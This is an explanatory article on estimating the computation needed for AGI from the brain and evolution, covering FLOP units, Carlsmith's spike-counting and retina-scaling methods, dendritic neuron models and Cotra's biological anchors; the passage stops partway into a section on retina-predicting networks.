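# Estimating the Compute Needed for AGI from Brains and Evolution, and Why the Estimates Differ

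## What is being estimated, and in what units

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have tried to work out how much computation it would need by studying the one known example of general intelligence, the human brain. Some estimate how fast a brain computes. Others estimate how much computation a brain performs while a child grows up, or how much all animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution.

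Published estimates of the brain's speed range from about 1e12 (a 1 followed by twelve zeros) to above 1e21 operations per second. Estimates of the total computation behind human-level intelligence range from about 1e24 operations for one person growing up to about 1e41 for evolution, and some revisions of the evolutionary figure reach 1e45 or more. Part of this spread comes from ignorance about how neurons work, but much of it arises because people often compare figures that answer different questions.

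### Amounts and rates

Most of this work measures the amount of computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A computer stores a floating-point number as a string of digits and an exponent, much as a chemist writes 6.02 × 10²³. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. The rate of computation is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Many authors write "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either the amount or the rate, so readers often have to infer which is meant from context.

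A brain that ran at 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, a little under 32 years, would perform 1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24 FLOP. To multiply numbers in this notation, one adds the exponents, and to divide them, one subtracts. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* explains that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra used this calculation to get her starting figure for the computation in a human upbringing.

How long a given amount of computation takes depends on the rate at which it is done. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, put the speed of a V100, a chip then common in AI work and priced at around $10,000, at about 1e14 FLOP/s. At that speed, one V100 would need 1e10 seconds, or more than three centuries, to perform 1e24 FLOP, while ten thousand running continuously would need about twelve days.

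An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e24 and 1e41 differ by seventeen orders of magnitude. On that scale a factor of two hardly matters, and authors in this field round freely. For example, assuming a childhood of 20 years rather than 32 makes no noticeable difference to the final figure.

FLOP/s measures only how fast a computer does arithmetic. The computer also has to store information and move it to where the arithmetic happens, and these are often the tighter limits. Carlsmith mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose large brain simulation had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step because he didn't have the roughly 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its connections. Carlsmith's own estimates assume that memory and communication are adequate, so they don't show whether a particular computer could do a brain's work. They also assume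 that enough FLOP, suitably arranged, could do the same tasks as a brain, but not that the brain itself performs anything like a FLOP.

### Running and training

Running compute is the rate of computation, in FLOP/s, that a finished system needs to work at human speed. Training compute is the total, in FLOP, used to produce the system by machine learning. In training, a program tries the system on many examples and after each batch slightly adjusts the system's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played nearly five million games against itself in training. Since every trial means running the system, training takes far more compute than a single use. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that takes about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

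Running compute has a fairly clear counterpart in the work an adult brain does each second, but training compute has no such counterpart. A newborn's brain already has a structure that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years, so one can count training from birth or from the first neurons. In its guide to Cotra's work, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the development of AI, identifies two ambiguities: how long the brain's "training" lasted, and how much computation took place at each point. The choice of starting point alone accounts for the difference between 1e24 and 1e41.

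### The parts of the brain that researchers count

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre to the neuron's junctions with other cells, called synapses. At a typical synapse, the spike releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, making that neuron more or less likely to fire.

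Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of the push in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the recent activity of the neurons on either side, among other things. These changes are called synaptic plasticity, and on the standard view they are a large part of how a brain learns. The parameters of an artificial neural network are loosely modelled on synaptic weights, which is one reason researchers find it natural to compare these networks with brains.

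The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Synapse counts are rougher. The estimates Carlsmith collects include 2.4e14 and about 1e15, and most authors use a figure between 1e14 and 1e15. That range works out to between 1,000 and 12,000 synapses per neuron.

The tenfold uncertainty about the number of synapses is too small to explain a billionfold disagreement about the brain's speed. Most of the disagreement is about what the parts do, and therefore about how many FLOP it would take to simulate the effect of one spike arriving at one synapse, and whether other processes in the cell need to be counted too. Better recordings may not settle this by themselves. Carlsmith cites a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of the chip, the methods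 found structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

### AGI and transformative AI

The amount of computation AGI needs depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is narrower than the full range of human cognitive work, because it excludes work that nobody pays for and covers only most of the rest, though it does require better than human performance. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that OpenAI considers its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, likely to mark the onset of AGI in this sense. If OpenAI is right, the computation used to train Astra is an upper limit on what AGI needs under the charter's definition, but not under one that requires the full range of human cognitive work.

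Cotra forecast transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she specified this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, because growth had risen from roughly 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution to roughly 1% after it. World growth is now about 3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration would bring it to something like 30%.

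An AI could meet one of these standards and miss the other. A system that did only scientific research, but did it extremely well, might transform the economy without being general. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* uses roughly this target: AI that can automate the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Conversely, a fully general system that cost more per hour than a human expert might change little. The distinction has affected the estimates less than one might expect. Epoch AI's guide suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same biological quantities under a somewhat different definition, and it is hard to see which of them would have changed. Brains provide evidence about abilities, but predicting economic effects from those abilities requires separate arguments.

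### Four kinds of claim

Even with the units and the target fixed, a figure such as "1e15 FLOP/s" can express quite different claims. The simplest is that this much compute is enough. Carlsmith illustrates this with someone who wants to build a brick bridge over a river and finds an old one already there. By counting its bricks, the builder can learn that 100,000 are enough. The count does not show the minimum, because the old bridge may contain more bricks than it needs.

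Claiming that 100,000 bricks are the minimum needed for a bridge is much stronger than claiming that they are enough, and it would take a theory of bridges to support it. Similarly, a machine that matched a person at every cognitive task on 1e13 FLOP/s would refute the claim that 1e15 is the minimum, but not the claim that 1e15 is enough. A machine that had 1e18 FLOP/s and still failed would refute neither claim, since its software might be at fault. The claim that a given amount of compute is enough is therefore both fairly safe to make and hard to test.

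A best guess expresses someone's uncertainty. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He also gave about 1e15 FLOP/s as his median for running one particular type of brain model. Shortening these estimates to "the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s" presents them as a measurement, which he was careful not to offer. He doubts that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has a clear meaning without further explanation, much as it is unclear how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge.

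Other figures are upper limits derived from physics. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so there is a limit to how many bits the brain can erase each second. In 2016, Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written on brain emulation, put this limit at about 2e22 erasures per second. The brain may perform far fewer, and the limit is in bit erasures rather than FLOP, so a further argument is needed to get from it to an amount of computing that would suffice for a machine.

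Forecasters can use bounds like these without trusting any single number. Karnofsky defends Cotra's method this way in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of it. The defence works only if the quantities really are bounds, and several of them began as best guesses.

### From a requirement to a date

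People want this estimate mainly to predict when AGI will arrive. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who made the best-known early forecasts of this kind, charted the growth of computing power and looked for the year in which affordable hardware would match the brain. The standard objection is that hardware is useless without the right software, and both men had further arguments in response. Cotra's 2020 draft report, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, addressed the objection by estimating training compute instead, because training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand.

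She first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, using several biological quantities, called biological anchors, as starting points. She then projected how much compute a developer could afford in each later year, given falling prices, rising budgets and algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress here means the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that if effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, grows at a steady rate, then a guess at the compute required gives a date when it will be available.

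Because training compute grows exponentially, very large differences in the compute required become moderate differences in time. According to Our World in Data, which publishes Epoch AI's figures, the computation used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. For the leading language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of about fivefold a year since 2020. At 4.3-fold a year, training compute grows tenfold every nineteen months, so going from 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP would take about 27 years if the pace held. But part of the growth has come from rising budgets, which cannot keep multiplying for decades. Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest national economy.

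As of December 2026, the highest training compute figure in Epoch AI's data is about 9.4e26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra. That is nearly a thousand times the 1e24 FLOP of the worked example and fourteen orders of magnitude below 1e41. About half of the notable models in the data have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so another model may have used more. The available figures are often estimates. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives Epoch AI's error margins as a factor of 3 either way for confident estimates, 10 for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones. The widest margin is about one and a half orders of magnitude, far smaller than the gap to 1e41.

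What a compute figure covers matters more when it is compared with a figure from biology. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that "training compute" means the final training run and excludes the experiments a company runs beforehand. The estimate of 1e41 FLOP for evolution, by contrast, includes every lineage that died out.

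## Counting neurons, synapses and spikes

The most common way to estimate running compute is to count the signals in a brain and estimate how much arithmetic each one requires. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method because it aims to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what a brain can do. Modelling every molecule would take far too much compute, so Carlsmith uses the signals that pass between cells to decide what to leave out. Processes inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing what the neuron sends to other cells. A model that turns the same inputs into the same outputs therefore captures the neuron's contribution, even if it ignores most of the chemistry in between.

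The budget has three parts:

total FLOP/s = standard signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard signalling covers the effect of spikes at synapses and the process that makes a neuron fire or stay silent. Learning covers the changes that experience leaves behind, and other signalling covers everything else, from slowly diffusing chemicals to electric fields. Carlsmith argues that standard signalling and learning fit within 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s and that the rest adds little. At the core of the argument is a product:

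1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

Others had used versions of this calculation for decades. In 1989 Ralph Merkle multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 1e16 synapse operations per second. In 1998 Nick Bostrom assumed 1e11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, to get about 1e17 operations per second. Such estimates range from about 1e12 to 1e17, and Carlsmith found that they differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they share an approach and would all be wrong if it were.

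### Synapses

New maps of brain tissue provide a check on the synapse count. A connectome is a map of the neurons and synapses in all or part of a nervous system. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists complete connectomes for the adult fruit fly and for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. For the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is about 4,400 synapses per neuron, well within the usual range.

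The ratio is rough because software detected the synapses, people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons, and many branches extend beyond the block. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and the team that mapped it has fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 cells. These maps make the usual synapse count look reasonable, but they don't narrow its range much.

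### How often neurons fire

The average firing rate has been harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used about 100 spikes per second as the average, but recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10.

In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie used the cortex's energy consumption to estimate how often its neurons fire. Each spike lets ions leak across the neuron's membrane, and molecular pumps then use energy to put them back. Subtracting the energy needed for upkeep from the cortex's total consumption, then dividing by the energy used per spike, gives the number of spikes the cortex can sustain. Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one every six seconds. When he chose every assumption to understate the energy used per spike, he still got only 0.94. He calculated that an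 average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

This largely explains why the older estimates are higher. With 1e14 synapses and one operation per spike, a rate of 100 spikes per second gives 1e16 operations per second, while Lennie's rate gives 1.6e13. Recording methods may also have misled people, because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

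Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, although the experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10. An average of 10 would raise the top of his compute range to 1e18. Lennie's figure also covers only the cortex, while about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for its role in movement. Leaving out the cerebellum may matter less than it seems to, since most of its neurons appear to have few synapses.

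Direct measurement can't yet determine the average firing rate. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers can image about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, but imaging is too slow to detect individual spikes in many types of neuron. Electrodes can detect the spikes but sample at most a few thousand cells. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so the energy argument is still the best way to estimate the average.

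### What one spike costs

On the simplest account, a spike only changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, which a computer can reproduce with one addition. The computer doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. In an artificial neural network, each unit passes on a graded number, and the next unit multiplies it by a weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP. But researchers usually compare that graded number to a firing rate, which a neuron needs several spikes to convey, so the comparison suggests fewer than two FLOP per spike.

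The addition also does not need to be precise. Most of the estimates Carlsmith collected for the information held in a synapse's strength are a few bits. He guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

Real synapses are more complicated than this. A spike releases chemicals with a probability that ranges from below 0.1 at some synapses to above 0.9 at others. Simulating this takes little more than generating a random number, unless the brain controls the randomness in some elaborate way. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that whether it does is an open question. The effect on the receiving neuron also rises and fades as channels in its membrane open and close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who treats this time course as central to what synapses do, allowed 40 FLOP per spike for it in 2010. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers this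 and leaves some room for whatever else the simple account misses.

Counting computation only when spikes arrive makes a much larger difference. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, that means 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, between 1,000 and 10,000 times the number of spikes arriving at synapses. Carlsmith regards the extra work as an engineering inefficiency, since a weight that is not changing needs no arithmetic. Simulators can avoid this work, as Ananthanarayanan and colleagues did in 2009 by updating neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived. If synapses do need continual updates, though, Carlsmith's range is too low by several orders of magnitude.

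### Working out when a neuron fires

A model also has to calculate whether each neuron's inputs add up to a spike. This takes roughly as much compute as processing the spikes that arrive at synapses. Synapses outnumber neurons by three or four orders of magnitude, but each synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds, while a typical model checks each neuron a thousand times a second.

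Neuron models differ greatly in detail. A unit in an artificial network adds up its inputs and applies a simple function, often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An integrate-and-fire model accumulates input over time until the voltage reaches a threshold, then fires and resets. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, published in 1952, uses differential equations to track how readily the membrane lets different ions through as its voltage changes. Izhikevich's model, which has two equations, needs about as much compute as integrate-and-fire but reproduces behaviour that integrate-and-fire can't, such as the way many cortical neurons fire less often under a steady stimulus. The compute figures below, except the one for the ReLU, rely on operation counts that Izhikevich published in 2004.

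| Neuron model | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 to 13 | 1 ms | 5,000 to 13,000 | about 1e15 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, ignoring the neuron's shape | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 1e17 |

Izhikevich's model needs about a hundredth of the compute of Hodgkin and Huxley's, and he argues that it loses little, because his equations differ from a whole class of detailed Hodgkin-Huxley-type models only by a change of coordinates. Carlsmith treats Izhikevich's model as a reasonable default and Hodgkin-Huxley as more than enough, so his range for this step is again 1e13 to 1e17.

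Simple models have done fairly well in tests. In a 2012 review, Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner reported that the models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. But the experimenters injected current straight into the bodies of cells in a dish, bypassing the dendrites, the branching fibres where most inputs arrive. How accurate a prediction has to be is also unclear. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting a conversation's volume, common sounds and turn-taking without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

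### Dendrites, and one neuron as a deep network

Inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite can have a combined effect larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and dendrites can produce spikes of their own. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per spike for such interactions, which took his upper estimate to 1e19 calculations per second.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason to expect a much smaller increase. A neuron with 1,000 inputs illustrates it, assuming one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinear step, meaning a step whose output is not proportional to its input. A model without dendrites adds up all the inputs and applies one nonlinear step, for 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are divided among ten dendritic branches, each branch sums 100 inputs and applies a nonlinear step, and the cell body combines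 the ten results and applies another, for 1,120 FLOP in all. A dendritic tree can't have more nonlinear steps than inputs, so the compute rises at most about elevenfold.

The argument works best for models that already update every input at every time step. Carlsmith's synapse estimate counts compute only for spikes, so adding 100 or 1,000 dendritic steps every millisecond could make it 100 or 1,000 times larger.

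Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, produced the best-known evidence that dendrites take a lot of compute to simulate. They fed random patterns of spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer simulation of one pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the same inputs. They needed a network of five to eight layers to match the cell accurately. After they removed the simulated cell's NMDA receptors, which let in more or less current depending on the local voltage, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. These receptors therefore seem to account for most of the difficulty.

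Carlsmith calculated the compute needed for a seven-layer version from an earlier draft. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in 128 channels, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million, more. The total is roughly 10 million multiply-add pairs per millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s. For 1e11 neurons, that is 2e21 FLOP/s, about 20,000 times the top of his range.

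He gave this result limited weight because it came from a single study, then unpublished, and the researchers thought a smaller network could probably do the job. They had also required very precise predictions of both voltage and spikes, which the brain may not need for its tasks. The size of a network that predicts a system also doesn't show what the system can do. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can perform a supercomputer's computations. Multiplying by 1e11 is a further problem because it treats every neuron as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, although about half of the brain's neurons are cerebellar granule cells with few synapses each.

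Later work confirmed the suspicion that a smaller network would do. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) fitted a neuron-like model to the same simulated cell. The model has about 20 internal memory values that fade at different speeds, and a small network that updates them from the incoming spikes. It needed about 53,000 parameters to reach the chosen standard of accuracy in predicting spikes, compared with around 10 million for the earlier network. A version that first summed the inputs along each stretch of dendrite needed about 8,000. That version treats each branch as a simple sum, so its success supports part of Amodei's argument. But dendrites still mattered, since an ordinary integrate-and-fire model fell well short of the standard.

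Spieler and colleagues emphasise parameters, but these can be roughly converted to FLOP/s. If the model uses each parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, then 8,000 parameters need about 1.6e7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.6e18 for 1e11 neurons. This is about a thousand times less than Carlsmith's figure for the seven-layer network, but still above his range. Running the original detailed simulation for every neuron would take something like 1e24 FLOP/s, on an estimate that Carlsmith calls very loose. Researchers have thus reduced the compute needed to reproduce the same simulated neuron by about six orders of magnitude, and a more efficient method may exist. These figures all concern a simulated neuron, and nobody can yet record every input to a real one to check whether the simulation is right.

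Complex neurons may still be worth the extra parameters and compute they need. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks of such neurons and varied their number and complexity. The tasks included adding two spoken digits and predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. With a fixed number of parameters, the networks did best with neurons of intermediate complexity. When the researchers quadrupled the number of parameters on the text task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. They found a similar optimum when they fixed the number of FLOP instead.

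These networks were tiny compared with a brain, but the result weakens the assumption that evolution would have kept neurons simple. It also shows that a network can make up for simpler neurons by having more of them. The compute needed to imitate each neuron in a brain may therefore be a poor guide to the compute needed to perform the brain's tasks with different components.

### Learning and other signals

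Many human tasks require learning, so the estimate has to include it. A Hebbian rule strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side, and takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Artificial networks mostly learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Calculating those effects takes about as much compute as running the network, so learning roughly doubles the total. In 2016 Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more elaborate synapse, with several variables that change at different speeds so that new memories need not overwrite old ones. Carlsmith estimates, very uncertainly, that it needs 2 to 30 times as much compute as a synapse with a single weight.

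Many lasting changes in the brain are slow. Over two weeks in one study, adult mice lost and grew only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form. A simulation could use a great many FLOP for each event that rare without needing much compute overall. Energy use is weak evidence that such changes need only modest compute. By Lennie's figures, standard signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, but chemistry that uses very little of a cell's energy can take a lot of compute to simulate.

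Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same range he uses for the spike's immediate effect. He considers this one of the least certain parts of the estimate. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may also tune its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the membrane. There are far more ion channels than synapses, so learning would then require much more compute.

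The remaining signals clearly affect behaviour in some cases, but they raise the compute estimate only if they require a lot of extra computation. Neuropeptides, for example, are signalling molecules that spread through the fluid between cells and affect whole groups of neurons. A neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but on one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Electrical synapses, which let current pass directly between cells, could add more computation because they carry signals continuously, so a model may have to update them at every time step. With millisecond steps, they would have to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses to keep the added computation small. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists tend to treat them as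 minor.

Adding up the separate ranges gives about 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith ignores the factor of three. He says he chose the limits by starting with one FLOP per spike and noticing that a hundredfold margin would cover many of the complications he knew of. The range is therefore a considered judgement about which models might be good enough, and its ends are not statistical limits.

### How much detail is enough

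In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software, at many levels of detail. These are some of their figures:

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 1e18 |
| The cell's metabolic chemistry | 1e25 |
| The states of protein complexes | 1e27 |
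| The random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons is above Carlsmith's whole range, although both concern spikes and synapses. Much of the gap arises because Sandberg and Bostrom counted computation at every time step, while Carlsmith counted computation at synapses only when there were spikes. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the right level of detail lay between spiking neurons and metabolic chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for those two levels differ by seven orders of magnitude, and people who attend such a workshop are not a representative sample of neuroscientists.

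Emulation is also a stricter goal than matching a brain's abilities. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the brain's outputs. AGI would need only the outputs, so it could do without much of the detail that an emulation requires.

Their own estimates of compute and memory use fairly simple neuron models, with one or five compartments. Simulating a mouse neuron this way takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, and a whole mouse brain takes about 1e14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. A single advanced chip in 2025 could do the arithmetic but had less than a third of the memory. If each human neuron needs as much compute and memory as a mouse neuron, 86 billion of them would take between 2.6e16 and 3.4e17 FLOP/s, close to the top of Carlsmith's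 range, and 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes of memory. Here too, memory and communication between chips are tighter limits than arithmetic.

Much of the disagreement over how much detail models need is about the burden of proof. Some neuroscientists start with simple models that have had some success and add detail only when the evidence requires it, while others start with the full biophysics and remove only what they have good reason to think doesn't matter. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate *C. elegans*, told Carlsmith that with so much unknown, one should plan for the worst case.

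Those who start with simple models can point to circuits where the details seem not to matter. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce rhythms that control its muscles, and simulated versions with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythm. A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions appears to carry out a few mathematical operations, such as multiplication, that a computer could do directly. These cases may be unrepresentative, because scientists make progress first on the circuits that are easiest to understand. Most models of the crab circuit also fail to reproduce how smoothly it switches between modes of operation.

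The usual counterexample is the worm. Its wiring diagram has been available since 1986, yet in 2020 Larson said that no model captured even half of its behaviour. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, by 2025 models based on the wiring diagram could reproduce some specific behaviours. Models of the whole fruit fly brain had correctly predicted how neurons respond and what certain circuits do in feeding and grooming, even though most such models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical adjustment of whole groups of neurons. But a few behaviours are a narrow test, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard the question of which details are necessary as unresolved. These models are limited mainly by a lack of data about how the neurons behave, so the slow progress in modelling the worm is little evidence that simulating neurons takes enormous amounts of computation.

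The better starting point depends on the purpose of the estimate. Someone who wants to be sure that a compute budget is large enough has good reason to include every detail that might matter. Including every such detail makes a best guess too high, because a process that nobody understands may still take little compute to imitate. Carlsmith treats how to do neuroscience and how to bet on where it will end up as separate questions, and he gives his range as an answer to the second.

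### The case for less than 1e13

The true requirement could also be below the whole range. Brains seem to use many neurons to represent the same thing, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable. In 2017 Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar noted that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. If a computer could track those variables directly, it might not need to model each cell. This could save a lot of compute, but how much depends on how hard it is to calculate how the variables change. Carlsmith did not try to estimate the saving.

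Evolution also worked under limits that engineers can partly escape. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on little energy, grow from a compact genome and work with slow, noisy parts. Some of its activity may exist only to cope with these limits. Leaving out whole regions, such as the cerebellum, would save less. Some people born without a cerebellum have only mild intellectual impairments, but others are severely affected, and some human tasks probably depend on it. The cerebellum also uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy, despite its many neurons.

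Counting a computer chip's parts can greatly overestimate the compute needed to match it. The V100 chip has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2e19 FLOP/s. Its actual capacity is about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Similarly, when enthusiasts simulated the 6502 microprocessor transistor by transistor, the simulation ran about a thousand times slower than the original chip, even though the computer running it had a clock about a thousand times faster.

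Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger, on the whole, than those for higher ones. But while transistors are known to do a chip's computing, nobody can be sure that neurons and synapses are the right parts of a brain to count. If important computation happens at a finer level, this method would give too low a figure.

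## Scaling up from parts of the brain that machines can imitate

Another approach avoids having to choose which parts of the brain to count. It starts with a job that both a piece of brain and a machine can do. The estimator measures the machine's FLOP/s on the job, works out what share of the brain does it, and divides:

FLOP/s for the whole brain = machine's FLOP/s on the task ÷ share of the brain that does the task

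If a program needs 1e11 FLOP/s to do the work of 1% of the brain, doing the work of the whole brain would take 1e13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It doesn't require knowing how the neurons do the job, but the estimate holds only if the program matches the tissue's performance and the rest of the brain is similar enough to that tissue for the result to scale.

### Moravec's retina

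The retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compared it with programs for robot vision. About a million fibres run from the retina to the brain, and each reports on edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, and robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So matching the retina takes:

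1e6 patches × 10 detections per second × 100 calculations = 1e9 calculations per second

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain. In a paper of the same year, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary computing power in the 2020s.

Size is only one possible basis for scaling. Carlsmith compared the brain with the retina in five ways:

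| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Calculations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 |
| Mass | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 |
| Volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 |

The choice of basis changes the answer by up to three orders of magnitude, even with the same estimate for the retina. Some of the spread comes from uncertainty about the retina itself. Moravec put its weight at 0.02 grams, and Rahul Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams. The rest comes from disagreement about which quantity best tracks computation. Anders Sandberg preferred to count neurons, because the same volume of tissue can be built in very different ways. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting them exaggerates the retina's share of the brain. If most computation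 happens at synapses, the last row is the most relevant. It falls within Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s from counting spikes, but it depends on a figure of about a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith could not find the source of that figure.

The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, and its signals flow mostly in one direction, with fewer loops. Those differences may suggest a higher estimate, but another could suggest a lower one. Moravec thought that evolution might have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

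### Networks that predict the retina's signals

Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, and adapts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. Researchers have tried to capture more of its behaviour by training neural networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did this in 2019 with recordings from salamanders, and Batty and colleagues in 2017 with recordings from primates.

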